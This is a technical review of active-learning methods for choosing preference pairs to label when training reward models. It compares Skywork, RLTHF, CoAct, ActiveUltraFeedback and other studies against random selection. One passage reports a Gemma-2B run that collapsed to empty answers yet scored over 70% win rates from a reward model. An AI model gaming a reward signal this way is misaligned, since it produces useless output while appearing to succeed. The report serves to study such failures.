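
A model can be calibrated on the whole pool and still be far too confident on one kind of request. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 pairs with a confidence of 0.55, and the model gets 450 of them wrong, as expected. It also contains 1,000 debugging questions with a confidence of 0.95. The model should get 50 of these wrong but gets 400 wrong. A developer who starts with the least confident pairs will label 1,000 other pairs before reaching any debugging questions.

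Gold labels reveal the problem much sooner. On 50 debugging questions in the gold set, the model would make about 20 errors instead of the two or three its confidence implies. Training on labels for confident errors also changes the scores more than training on labels for uncertain ones.

Skywork's loop retrieves pairs regardless of the reward model's confidence in them, so it can find confident errors that the low-confidence rule would leave until last.

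### Near-ties in reward

A reward model can be unsure because two answers are almost equally good, or because it has seen too few similar pairs to estimate the difference. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that takes both into account. For each pair, they compute an estimate Δ and a margin of error D, so that the true difference probably lies between Δ − D and Δ + D. They then label the pair with the largest

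D − |Δ|.

This is how far the margin of error must shrink before the interval excludes zero and the ranking is settled. A pair with Δ = 3 and D = 2 scores −1, because the whole interval lies on one side of zero. A pair with Δ = 0.1 and D = 0.5 scores 0.4. Choosing pairs by interval width alone would start with the first pair, whose ranking is already settled.

Zhao and Jun prove a guarantee for a more elaborate version, which plans how to divide each batch of labels among the pairs. With a probability as close to 1 as the developer likes, the resulting model ranks every pair in the pool correctly. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

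ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ*)².

Here z is the list of numbers that describes a pair, zᵀθ* is the pair's true score difference, λ gives the share of labels that goes to each pair, and H(λ) measures the information those labels provide. Pairs with a small true difference make ρ* large, and halving every difference roughly quadruples ρ*.

They also show that no method with the same guarantee can improve much on this term. Apart from logarithmic factors and a fixed constant, such a method could improve on it by at most a factor of about 1.2 if the largest true score difference is 2, and about 19 if it is 5.

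Zhao and Jun analyse the simple rule, labelling the pair with the widest interval, in one idealised case. There are d unrelated pairs, one with a small true difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. The simple rule needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², compared with d + 1/ε² for their rule. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

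These results depend on strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and no pair may be an exact tie. The developer must also be able to get repeated, independent labels for the same pair. In practice, a reward model's features may leave out what makes an answer good. The interval can then be narrow but centred on the wrong value, so the rule skips a pair that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

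Ranking every pair correctly is also expensive. If the true difference between two answers is 0.1, annotators pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 3,100 labels to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. Few developers would pay for that many labels to rank two nearly equal answers.

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, training only the final layer of a reward model and collecting labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with this rule predicted held-out preferences better than those trained with the other rules. Choosing the smallest Δ did worse at first but nearly as well by the end. When the reward models were used to choose the best of eight answers, some of the differences between rules were within the margin of error.

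### Disagreement and diversity

Another way to tell a real tie from a lack of data is to train several reward models, each with a different random start or a different part of the data. If model m gives the first answer a probability p_m of being better, a common score for their disagreement is

H(average of p_m) − average of H(p_m), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If two models both give a probability of 0.5, the score is 0 because their predictions are the same. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5 but the score is 0.71. A new label for that pair would show which model is right.

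Models can agree and still all be wrong, especially if they learned from similar labels. Liu and colleagues used several reward models to decide whether to keep or flip an existing label, and had people check those decisions.

| Models used to filter the labels | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
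| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best Stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best Stage 1 model and gold reward model | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier models was no better than using the larger one alone. Combining the Stage 1 model, trained on silver labels, with the gold reward model, trained on human labels, did slightly better than either model alone. This suggests that an ensemble is more useful if its members were trained on different kinds of labels.

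Diversity rules ignore the model's verdicts and spread the labels over the pool. A simple one labels the pair whose nearest labelled neighbour is farthest away. A more formal one, D-optimal design, chooses the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix H. Adding a pair z multiplies this determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z,

which is large if the existing labels say little about pairs like z. In Zhao and Jun's test, D-optimal design did well early on but then levelled off. Diversity rules also tend to select oddities, such as garbled text, because these are far from everything else. They are probably most useful for choosing among candidates that another rule has already found.

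### Generated failures

A pool may contain no example of a particular failure. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, therefore generate new answers that the reward model scores wrongly. They start from a pair with a known label and use a language model trained on the same preferences, which should write good answers. At each step, they take its k most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) and choose the one with the lowest

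r − α log π,

where r is the reward for the text so far, π is the token's probability and α controls how much fluency matters. The result should still be a good answer, but one with a low score. For the opposite failure, a bad answer with a high score, they use a language model trained on reversed labels and choose the token with the highest r + α log π. The paper prints a plus sign in the first formula too, but that would favour improbable tokens and defeat the stated purpose of keeping the text fluent.

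A new good answer counts as a failure if the reward model scores it below the original rejected answer, and a new bad answer counts as one if it scores above the original preferred answer. Each new answer keeps the label of the answer it replaces, so the method needs no new annotation. The researchers then add the corrected pairs to the training data and retrain the model.

They generate variants only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training the most. The model ranks these pairs correctly with the most confidence, so a rule that labels low-confidence pairs first would label them last. That 5% is about 2,100 pairs in one of their two datasets and about 3,800 in the other.

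For preferred answers, the method found failures more effectively than making random edits or asking a language model to vary listed attributes, but it had no clear advantage for rejected answers. Retraining generally made the reward models less sensitive to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, without reducing their accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

The main risk is that an inherited label may be wrong. If the search makes a good answer worse, the reward model's low score is correct, and training on the inherited label teaches it a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 judge whether the variants still fitted their labels, and they suggest collecting human labels to improve the data further. Some generated answers may also be so unusual that no language model in training would produce them, in which case the reward model's error on them does little harm.

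### Six pairs under three rules

Suppose a developer can afford to label two of the six pairs below. The last column is unknown until someone labels them.

| Pair | Similarity to nearest gold error | Size of Δ | Confidence | Margin of error D | D minus size of Δ | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Debugging in Python | 0.92 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | −2.2 | Wrong |
| B. Debugging in JavaScript | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.9 | −1.1 | Right |
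| C. Two versions of an email | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Right |
| D. Two lunch recipes | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Wrong |
| E. Tax question in Swahili | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 1.5 | Wrong |
| F. Dose of a medicine | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.7 | −1.8 | Wrong |

Searching near gold errors selects A and B, the low-confidence rule selects C and D, and Zhao and Jun's rule selects E and C. Only the first method finds the confident mistake on A. The model is fairly confident on E but has seen little relevant data there, and only Zhao and Jun's rule selects it.

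None of the three selects F, because the gold set has no similar error, the model's confidence is high, and its margin of error is small. But the model is wrong about F, and the question could matter a great deal. If the developer picked two pairs at random, F would be among them one time in three.

A developer can also combine rules, for example by retrieving neighbours of gold errors and then ranking them by disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing their similarity search with a rule that selects the pairs expected to reduce uncertainty most for a given human labelling budget. Late in the project, they considered having language models describe how the two answers in each pair differ and using the descriptions to prioritise pairs, but decided this would cost too much for millions of pairs.

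### Why some labels should be random

Pair F shows why a developer should spend part of the budget on pairs drawn at random from the pool. If an unknown failure region contains 2% of the pool, a random sample of 100 pairs has an 87% chance of including at least one from it. The sample includes only two on average, too few to confirm a failure region. But if the reward model is confidently wrong on one of them, the developer knows where to search next.

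Labelling randomly chosen examples also keeps the training data closer to the examples the model will score in use. Suppose debugging questions make up 4% of the pool but receive 40% of the new labels, and the shorter answer is labelled better in most of them. The reward model may learn to score short answers higher on every kind of question. Similarly, in Min and colleagues' experiment, changing labels to counter a bias towards long answers reduced accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better.

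The random share also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate on the pool, which targeted labels can't give without a correction.

### Correcting a biased sample

The usual correction is to give each labelled pair an importance weight,

w = (probability of drawing the pair at random) / (probability of drawing it under the sampling rule).

In the debugging example, each debugging pair gets a weight of 0.04/0.40, or 0.1, and every other pair gets 0.96/0.60, or 1.6. If the model errs on 40% of debugging questions and 20% of the rest, its true error rate on the pool is 20.8%. The unweighted sample gives 28%, because it contains too many debugging questions. The weighted estimate is 0.4 × 0.1 × 40% + 0.6 × 1.6 × 20%, or 20.8%.

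The correction fails if the rule gives some pairs no chance of selection, as nearest-neighbour retrieval does. A rule that always takes the top 1,000 candidates provides no information about the others, and weighting the selected pairs cannot make up for that.

The weights become unstable if the rule draws some pairs very rarely, because a few labels then dominate the estimate. A useful check is the effective sample size,

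n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

Suppose half of the pool receives only 10 of 1,000 labels. Each of those 10 labels has a weight of 50, and the effective sample size (n_eff) is about 40. A mistake in one of those 10 labels would change the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points.

A developer can limit this problem by drawing a fraction ε of the labels at random, which keeps every weight at or below 1/ε. With ε = 0.2, the neglected half of the pool gets about 108 labels instead of 10, the largest weight falls from 50 to 4.6, and n_eff rises to about 385.

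Weights are easier to justify for measuring the error rate than for training. In the debugging example, full weighting would reduce the influence of debugging pairs on the training loss to 4%, their share of the pool, which would cancel the emphasis the developer wanted. The developer could instead leave the targeted pairs unweighted, train on several mixtures of targeted and random pairs, and compare the results on held-out data.

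### People, language models or both

Liu and colleagues compared labelling methods by relabelling their gold pairs with each one and counting how often the new labels matched the original human labels.

| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
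| The full recipe, with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People without tools matched the gold labels more often than language models alone did, by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. By this measure, a human label adds more on subjective pairs, but Skywork's annotators start with the objective ones. Liu and colleagues also found that language models were more efficient and reliable than non-expert annotators for mathematics and coding.

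The reference labels put people without tools at a disadvantage. Annotators made these labels using search engines and language models, so a method that uses similar tools is more likely to reproduce them, including any mistakes. The results also come without sample sizes, so it is unclear whether the difference between 76% and 77% is due to chance.

The full recipe's result may partly reflect human labels leaking into the prompts. The recipe gives the labelling models similar gold pairs as worked examples, but in this test the pairs to be labelled are themselves gold pairs. Each pair's closest match is itself, so its human label would appear in the prompt unless the team excluded it, and they don't mention doing so.

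Near-copies could cause the same problem. The embedding leaves out the two answers, so pairs with the same prompt will usually be very close together. Deduplication removes a pair only if its conversation, preferred answer and rejected answer all match another pair's, so pairs that share a prompt and only one answer remain.

The language models can't have been shown every pair's own label and copied it, because agreement would then have been close to 100%. But partial leakage could explain the whole gain from retrieval. If the models copied every leaked label, leaks in 46% of objective pairs would be enough to raise agreement from 87% to 93%, and leaks in 30% of subjective pairs would be enough to raise it from 77% to 84%. To rule this out, the team could repeat the test and exclude from retrieval every pair with the same prompt, including the pair itself.

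### Predicting which pairs need a person

A developer who can afford human labels for only some pairs has to decide which ones. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method that learns this from data. The researchers first built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 preference pairs labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They then followed four steps:

1. They made many versions of the dataset, each with human labels for some pairs and GPT-4 labels for the rest.
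2. They trained a reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench.
3. They fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the RewardBench score from the kinds of pairs that received human labels, such as the number with long prompts or with similar answers.
4. They used the regression to predict the scores of many new mixtures without training on them, and chose the best.

The chosen mixture, which used human labels for about 37% of the pairs, beat the all-human version of MultiPref on RewardBench. At $1 for a human label and one cent for a model label, labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost about $3,760, compared with $10,000 for human labels alone. Miranda reports similar patterns on other preference datasets.

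Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. This may be because GPT-4 handles simple cases well enough, while very complex ones are as hard for people as for the model. The result is evidence against a policy of sending people the hardest pairs.

The method takes a lot of labelling to start, because the regression needs pairs with both kinds of label. It also optimises for a single benchmark, RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. The best mixture for RewardBench may therefore not be the best for a developer's own users.

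### Letting a language model label what it can

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, ACL 2026) chooses pairs and their labellers together. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model writes eight solutions to each question. The solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred one, and the solution with the rarest becomes the rejected one.

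If six of the eight solutions reach the same final answer, the consistency is 6/8. Above a threshold, the method usually accepts the pair without further checks. It sends 300 pairs per round to a more reliable judge, called the oracle, and chooses them in two ways:

- From the pairs below the threshold, it takes the least consistent.
- From the pairs above it, it takes those whose questions are farthest from any question the oracle has confirmed the model solved correctly.

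The second group should contain confident errors, which a rule based on consistency alone would miss. CoAct needs no earlier example of a failure because it searches far from known successes, whereas Skywork searches close to known failures. In the last round with Llama-3-8B, 83% to 87% of the pairs selected by distance were wrong, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 74% of the pairs selected for being the least consistent above the threshold.

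The next table shows the share of test questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly after four rounds. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH contains competition problems, and WebInstruct contains physics.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Random selection | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Best competing uncertainty rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
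| CoAct, oracle labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| CoAct, complete | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The complete CoAct method did best on all three, but with oracle labels only, it did worse than the best competing rule every time. The complete method's advantage therefore comes from the pairs the model labelled itself and the new questions it generated from ones it had solved. A high error rate among the selected pairs did not by itself make them better training data.

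Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on how much self-made labels can help. With N_o correct oracle labels and N_a self-made labels, of which a share e is wrong, the remaining gap to the best possible model shrinks by a factor of at least

√(1 + N_a(1 − 2e)²/N_o).

With 300 oracle labels and 3,000 self-made ones, of which 20% are wrong, the factor is about 2.1. The proof assumes the wrong labels are random. When a model gives the same wrong answer eight times, its errors are systematic, and adding more of these wrong labels could reinforce the mistake.

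The oracle in the main experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, not a person. GPT-5 gave comparable results without the answers, so Xu and colleagues conclude that strong language models can replace human labellers. They tested this only on questions with a definite answer. A request for a letter of condolence has no final answer to compare, so a developer using CoAct for such requests would need another measure of consistency and probably human judges.

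## Does targeted labelling save labels?

Targeted labelling saves labels if a reward model reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels on targeted pairs than on randomly chosen ones. To find out, a developer has to train one model on each kind of pair and compare them. A high error rate among the selected pairs isn't enough to prove that targeting saves labels, as CoAct's results showed.

### A matched-budget test

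A fair comparison meets five conditions:

1. Targeted and random selection get the same labelling budget.
2. The same people or language models label both sets of pairs, without knowing which is which.
3. Selection is the only difference. If one side gets extra filtering, so does the other.
4. Each side gets several training runs with different random seeds.
5. The test set has played no part in choosing pairs, checkpoints or settings.

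A comparison between targeted and random labelling has to count the labels that guide the selection. If a developer labels 300 examples for a gold set and then 1,000 examples similar to the ones the reward model got wrong, random selection should get 1,300 labels. The comparison can leave out the 300 if the project needs the gold set anyway, for instance to choose checkpoints.

The developer then has to convert any gain in accuracy into labels saved. Suppose accuracy with random labels rises by 2 points each time their number doubles, and the same number of targeted labels gives 1 extra point. Random selection would need √2, or about 1.4, times as many labels to catch up, so targeting saves about 29%. If the gain from random labels has shrunk to half a point per doubling, random selection would need four times as many labels to match the same extra point, so targeting saves 75%. The developer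 can estimate the gain per doubling by testing with several different numbers of labels.

Small gains take many runs to detect. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two methods is about ±1.4 points with three runs of each method, and about ±0.6 points with ten.

### What Skywork's ablations compare

Liu and colleagues tracked the average benchmark score of their reward model through the eight iterations of Stage 1, using an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. At each point they trained on all the pairs collected so far, but treated the labels in different ways.

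| Iteration | Original labels | Filtered without human guidance | Filtered with human guidance | Human guidance, rejected labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The version without human guidance used the best reward model and language models to filter the same pairs, but gave the language models no gold examples. After eight iterations, the version with human guidance scored 4.8 points higher. Flipping the rejected labels added another 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. This makes sense because flipping a label helps only if it was wrong.

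These effects are large, but they are weak evidence about targeting, because every column uses pairs that the loop had already chosen through the same error-driven search. No column gives the result for the same number of random pairs.

In the fifth iteration, all four scores rose by at least 1.2 points, even with the original labels. The pairs added in that round were probably unusually useful, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters. Without a comparison with randomly chosen pairs, we can't tell whether searching for neighbours of errors caused the gains.

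In a second experiment, run for the first iteration only, Liu and colleagues added pairs drawn at random from the pool to the seed data and compared ways of curating them. Filtering with language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, while human curation brought it 2.3 points above the seed model. Placing similar gold pairs in the language models' prompt scored 0.9 points higher than using the language models alone. They call this last step "adaptive retrieval", a name they also use for the search near errors. Because the new pairs were chosen at random, the experiment tests only the use of gold pairs as worked examples, not that search.

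Liu and colleagues say they couldn't rerun the whole pipeline with individual components removed, because each iteration depends on the last and annotation is slow. Comparing targeted labelling with labelling random pairs for a single iteration would have been much cheaper. Stage 1 used fewer than a million pairs, or at most about 125,000 per iteration. At the paper's illustrative price of five cents per silver label, labelling that many random pairs would cost at most about $6,250.

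They also report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model. This is good evidence that label quality can matter more than quantity, but it doesn't show that those 290,000 pairs were better than another 290,000 curated just as carefully.

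### How good the finished reward models are

The finished 8-billion-parameter model averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The experimental version that was also trained on flipped pairs averages 88.6. Benchmark scores can reflect overfitting, but two other tests gave consistent results.

On a private set of human judgements, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team also used its reward models to train chat models with reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.9 with the new reward model and 34.4 with the company's previous 27-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.3 with the new reward model and 49.0 with the previous one.

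The pipeline as a whole produces strong reward models. But the language models that supplied the labels average 86.0 on the same seven benchmarks when they vote together, almost exactly the score of the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Much of that model's quality could therefore come from good labellers and a lot of data, regardless of which pairs the loop selected.

### RLTHF and disputed training labels

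*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, makes a much more direct claim about saving labels. The method starts with a dataset labelled by a language model and looks for the labels that people should correct. It does this using a reward model's disagreement with the labels it was trained on, without a gold set or a search for neighbours.

The researchers train a reward model on the machine labels, then compute a score gap (the labelled winner's score minus the loser's) for every training pair. They sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and plot the gaps as a curve. A large positive gap indicates strong agreement with the label, while a negative gap means the model scores the labelled loser higher, perhaps because the label contradicts a pattern the model learned from the rest of the data.

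The curve bends sharply in two places. Most labels are correct above the first bend, the elbow, and many are wrong below the second, the knee. The method also uses the negative of the elbow's value as a threshold. If the elbow is at a gap of 3, pairs with a gap below −3 contradict the learned pattern so strongly that the method can flip their labels without human review, and people start labelling at −3. The table assumes a knee at 0.5.

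| Score gap | What the method does |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | Keeps the machine label |
| Between 0.5 and 3 | Keeps the machine labels in the upper part and leaves out those nearest the knee |
| Between −3 and 0.5 | Has people label pairs, starting near −3 |
| Below −3 | Flips the machine label |

Two settings control the next round of training. The back-off ratio sets how many doubtful pairs near the knee the method leaves out. The amplification ratio sets how many times each human-labelled pair appears in the training data. It is normally four, so that a few thousand human labels still have a noticeable effect alongside many more machine labels.

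Xu and colleagues ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset and had people label 4% of that quarter per round, or 1% of the full dataset. The table gives accuracy on separate test pairs.

| Dataset | Start, with GPT-4o labels | After targeted human labels | Human labels, as a share of the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs) | 74.7% | 89.6% | 6% |
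| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 78.8% | 88.0% | 7% |

HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700 labels. Xu and colleagues report that, with that many labels, targeting increased accuracy 15.9 times as much per human label as random selection did. On TL;DR, the ratio was 5.3.

### Why the 15.9-fold figure overstates the saving

The ratio is large mainly because random selection gained so little, only about 0.9 points (14.9 divided by 15.9). Half a point more from random labels would have lowered the ratio to about 10, and half a point less would have raised it to about 34. The ratio also compares gains at a single budget, so it doesn't mean that random selection would need 15.9 times as many labels to reach 89.6%.

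The random baseline also differed in more than how pairs were selected. Xu and colleagues describe it as GPT labels plus human labels for randomly chosen pairs, and don't mention back-off or amplification. Their ablation shows how much these two steps matter. It started from the labels of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, and ran for five rounds.

| Version of the method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
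| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no back-off or amplification | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Complete method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

On HH-RLHF, targeted labels without back-off and amplification scored only 0.1 points higher than no human labels. The paper doesn't test random human labels with those two steps. If that version also scored in the high 80s, the improvement would come from cleaning and weighting the data.

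Selection probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. If a quarter of the machine labels are wrong, a random human label corrects a mistake 25% of the time, while a label chosen by a perfect selection rule always corrects one. By this measure, selection can make each label at most four times as useful.

Concentrating the labels in a quarter of the data may have helped too. After six rounds, people had labelled 24% of that quarter, nearly as many pairs as one would expect to be wrong. The same number of labels spread over the whole dataset could have corrected at most 6% of the pairs.

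The "human" labels in these experiments came from the datasets' public labels, and nobody labelled any pairs specifically for the experiments. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the public labels, then flipped every label that didn't match its prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and they treated the altered labels as the truth in all experiments.

There is a reasonable case for flipping labels. Both datasets contain many annotation mistakes, and a language model trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels beat a reference model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a model trained on the original labels. But the altered labels all agree with one reward model, so another reward model can learn them far more easily than real human judgements. Annotators agreed only 63% of the time on one early set of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, which would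 make 90% accuracy on individual annotators' labels hard to reach.

The change also favours targeting in particular. RLTHF sends people the pairs that are difficult for the reward model, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human errors tend to occur among the same pairs. The experiment removed many of these errors in advance, whereas a real project's labels would contain them.

Some of the evidence supports labelling in several rounds, which did up to 4.2 points better than labelling everything at once with the same total budget. Splitting the budget into more, smaller rounds brought no clear benefit, so Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

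### A test in which random selection holds its own

Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to a matched comparison in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model writes the answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. They gave active and random selection the same labelling and training budgets, and used three random seeds for the main comparisons.

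The active rule first chooses the prompts on which the language model is least certain what to write, measured by the average of −log π(y) over its sampled answers. From the answers to those prompts, it then chooses the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward, a score based on how much training has changed each answer's probability.

The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from a small, easily fooled reward model to GPT-5. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of its starting version on harmlessness prompts, according to two of the stronger judges.

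| Judge | Language model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection had no consistent advantage. On harmlessness, it had the higher average in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. With GPT-5-mini as the judge and Qwen3-1.7B as the model, it did almost 19 points worse, far more than the variation between seeds could explain.

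Win rates can also mislead. In one run, Gemma-2B learned to return empty answers. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate according to the reward model was above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested the models on seven ordinary benchmarks, where active selection did have one benefit. With the two weaker reward models as judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of about 10 to 12 points of accuracy under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but less than half a point under active selection.

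A full cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, a factor of 20.2. Whether this matters depends on the price of labels. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. That is less than the price of a typical human label, but a lot compared with the price of labels from a reward model, which are almost free and so don't need to be saved.

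Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, which doesn't look for known errors or examples similar to them. They also trained language models directly instead of reward models. Their result is a good reason to include a random baseline, but it can't show that a gold-set loop would fail.

### Choosing answers that differ more in quality

The most useful comparison for reward models is in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 30 language models to answer each of about 60,000 prompts, and compared rules for choosing which two answers a judge should rate. Every rule had the same prompts and the same judge. They then trained a new reward model on each set of labels and tested it on RewardBench 2.

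During selection, a group of small networks estimates a score r for each answer and an uncertainty σ. A rule called DeltaUCB chooses the two answers, j and k, with the largest possible gap in quality:

(r_j + βσ_j) − (r_k − βσ_k),

where β determines how much weight uncertainty gets. Another rule, InfoMax, chooses the pair whose predicted probability of winning is most uncertain. Suppose β is 1 and three answers have these estimates:

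| Answer | Score r | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.5 |

DeltaUCB selects A and C, which have a possible gap of 2.2 + 1.5 = 3.7. InfoMax selects A and B, because either could be better. A second new rule, DRTS, also favours a wide gap but adds randomness. It draws plausible scores for the answers twice, then pairs the best answer from one draw with the worst from the other.

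The next table gives the percentage-point gain over the starting model for the reward models and for language models trained with DPO on the same data.

| Selection rule | Answers the judge must rate per prompt | Gain for reward models | Average gain for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | 2 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
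| Best and worst of all answers | 30 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| A small and a large Qwen model | 0 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues measured how much their results vary by chance, and they treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for language models as insignificant. By that standard, DeltaUCB clearly beats random selection for training reward models. InfoMax, which chooses the pairs the model is least sure about, doesn't, so it was a poor use of labels here, even though active learning traditionally selects examples by uncertainty.

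The paper's best-known claim, that one-sixth of the data is enough, applies to language models. They did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB than on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, which saves roughly a third of the labels.

These savings don't carry over directly to Skywork's setting. The rules choose among answers to a prompt, while Skywork's loop searches for prompts that resemble known errors in a pool where each pair's answers are fixed. The labels also came from a language model, and generating 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of computing. On a different set of prompts, from Skywork's earlier data, the original preference pairs trained better reward models than any of the new selections.

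### Finding confident mistakes in reasoning problems

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, which gives targeting a stronger signal. An early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution. Labelling each step is expensive, but checking the final answer takes almost no effort.

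A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. The other 20% were the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions, right or wrong. The selection therefore concentrated on wrong solutions that the model scored highly, which uncertainty sampling would select last.

They estimated from the slopes of the two learning curves that this method needed about 2.6 times fewer labels than uniform selection. A larger reward model supplied the labels in this experiment, so the figure doesn't measure savings with human annotators. Retraining the selecting model between rounds was unstable and gave no further improvement, so other loops that rely on repeated retraining may have the same problem.

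In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study problems where even the correct answer is expensive to obtain. Their language model writes several solutions to each problem and trains on the most common final answer as if it were correct. This works for a while, but then performance collapses because the model keeps reinforcing its own mistakes. A few verified answers could prevent that, if the developer knew which problems to get them for.

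They measure the value of a verified answer by how much it would change the training signal. In the usual algorithm for this kind of training, each solution gets a reward of 1 or 0, and its advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The corrective advantage gap is

‖A − Ã‖,

where A contains the advantages under the true answer and Ã those under the most common answer. The gap is zero if the most common answer is right.

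Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer. If two of the others are right, the gap is about 5.3. If none of the eight is right, every solution gets the same reward under the true answer, so all the true advantages are zero and the gap is only 2.8. The label corrects a mistake in both cases, but in the first it also identifies which solutions the model should imitate.

Using the true answers to choose the problems with the largest gaps improved training more than random selection did on three Qwen models. With the other selection rules, including random, training still ended in collapse. This shows how much a perfect rule could gain, but nobody can use such a rule, because it needs the labels before anyone has bought them.

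The practical version, CARE, predicts the gap from features such as the length of the solutions and how much they agree. With verified answers for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat training with no verified answers and came much closer to the performance of training with all of them. Like RLTHF, it also discards doubtful machine labels and gives less weight to uncertain ones, so part of its advantage may come from this cleaning of the labels.

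### Why the results differ

None of these experiments compares Skywork's rule with random selection using newly collected human labels. But several differences between the experiments could explain why targeting sometimes helps a lot and sometimes not at all.

One factor is how much the candidates vary. Melikidze and colleagues chose between answers from 30 language models of very different ability, so a random pair was often much less informative than the best one. Oh and colleagues chose between answers that a single model wrote to the same prompt. Their rule also favoured wide gaps between answers, but there may have been few to find. Skywork's pool comes from more than 40 sources, which leaves more room for selection.

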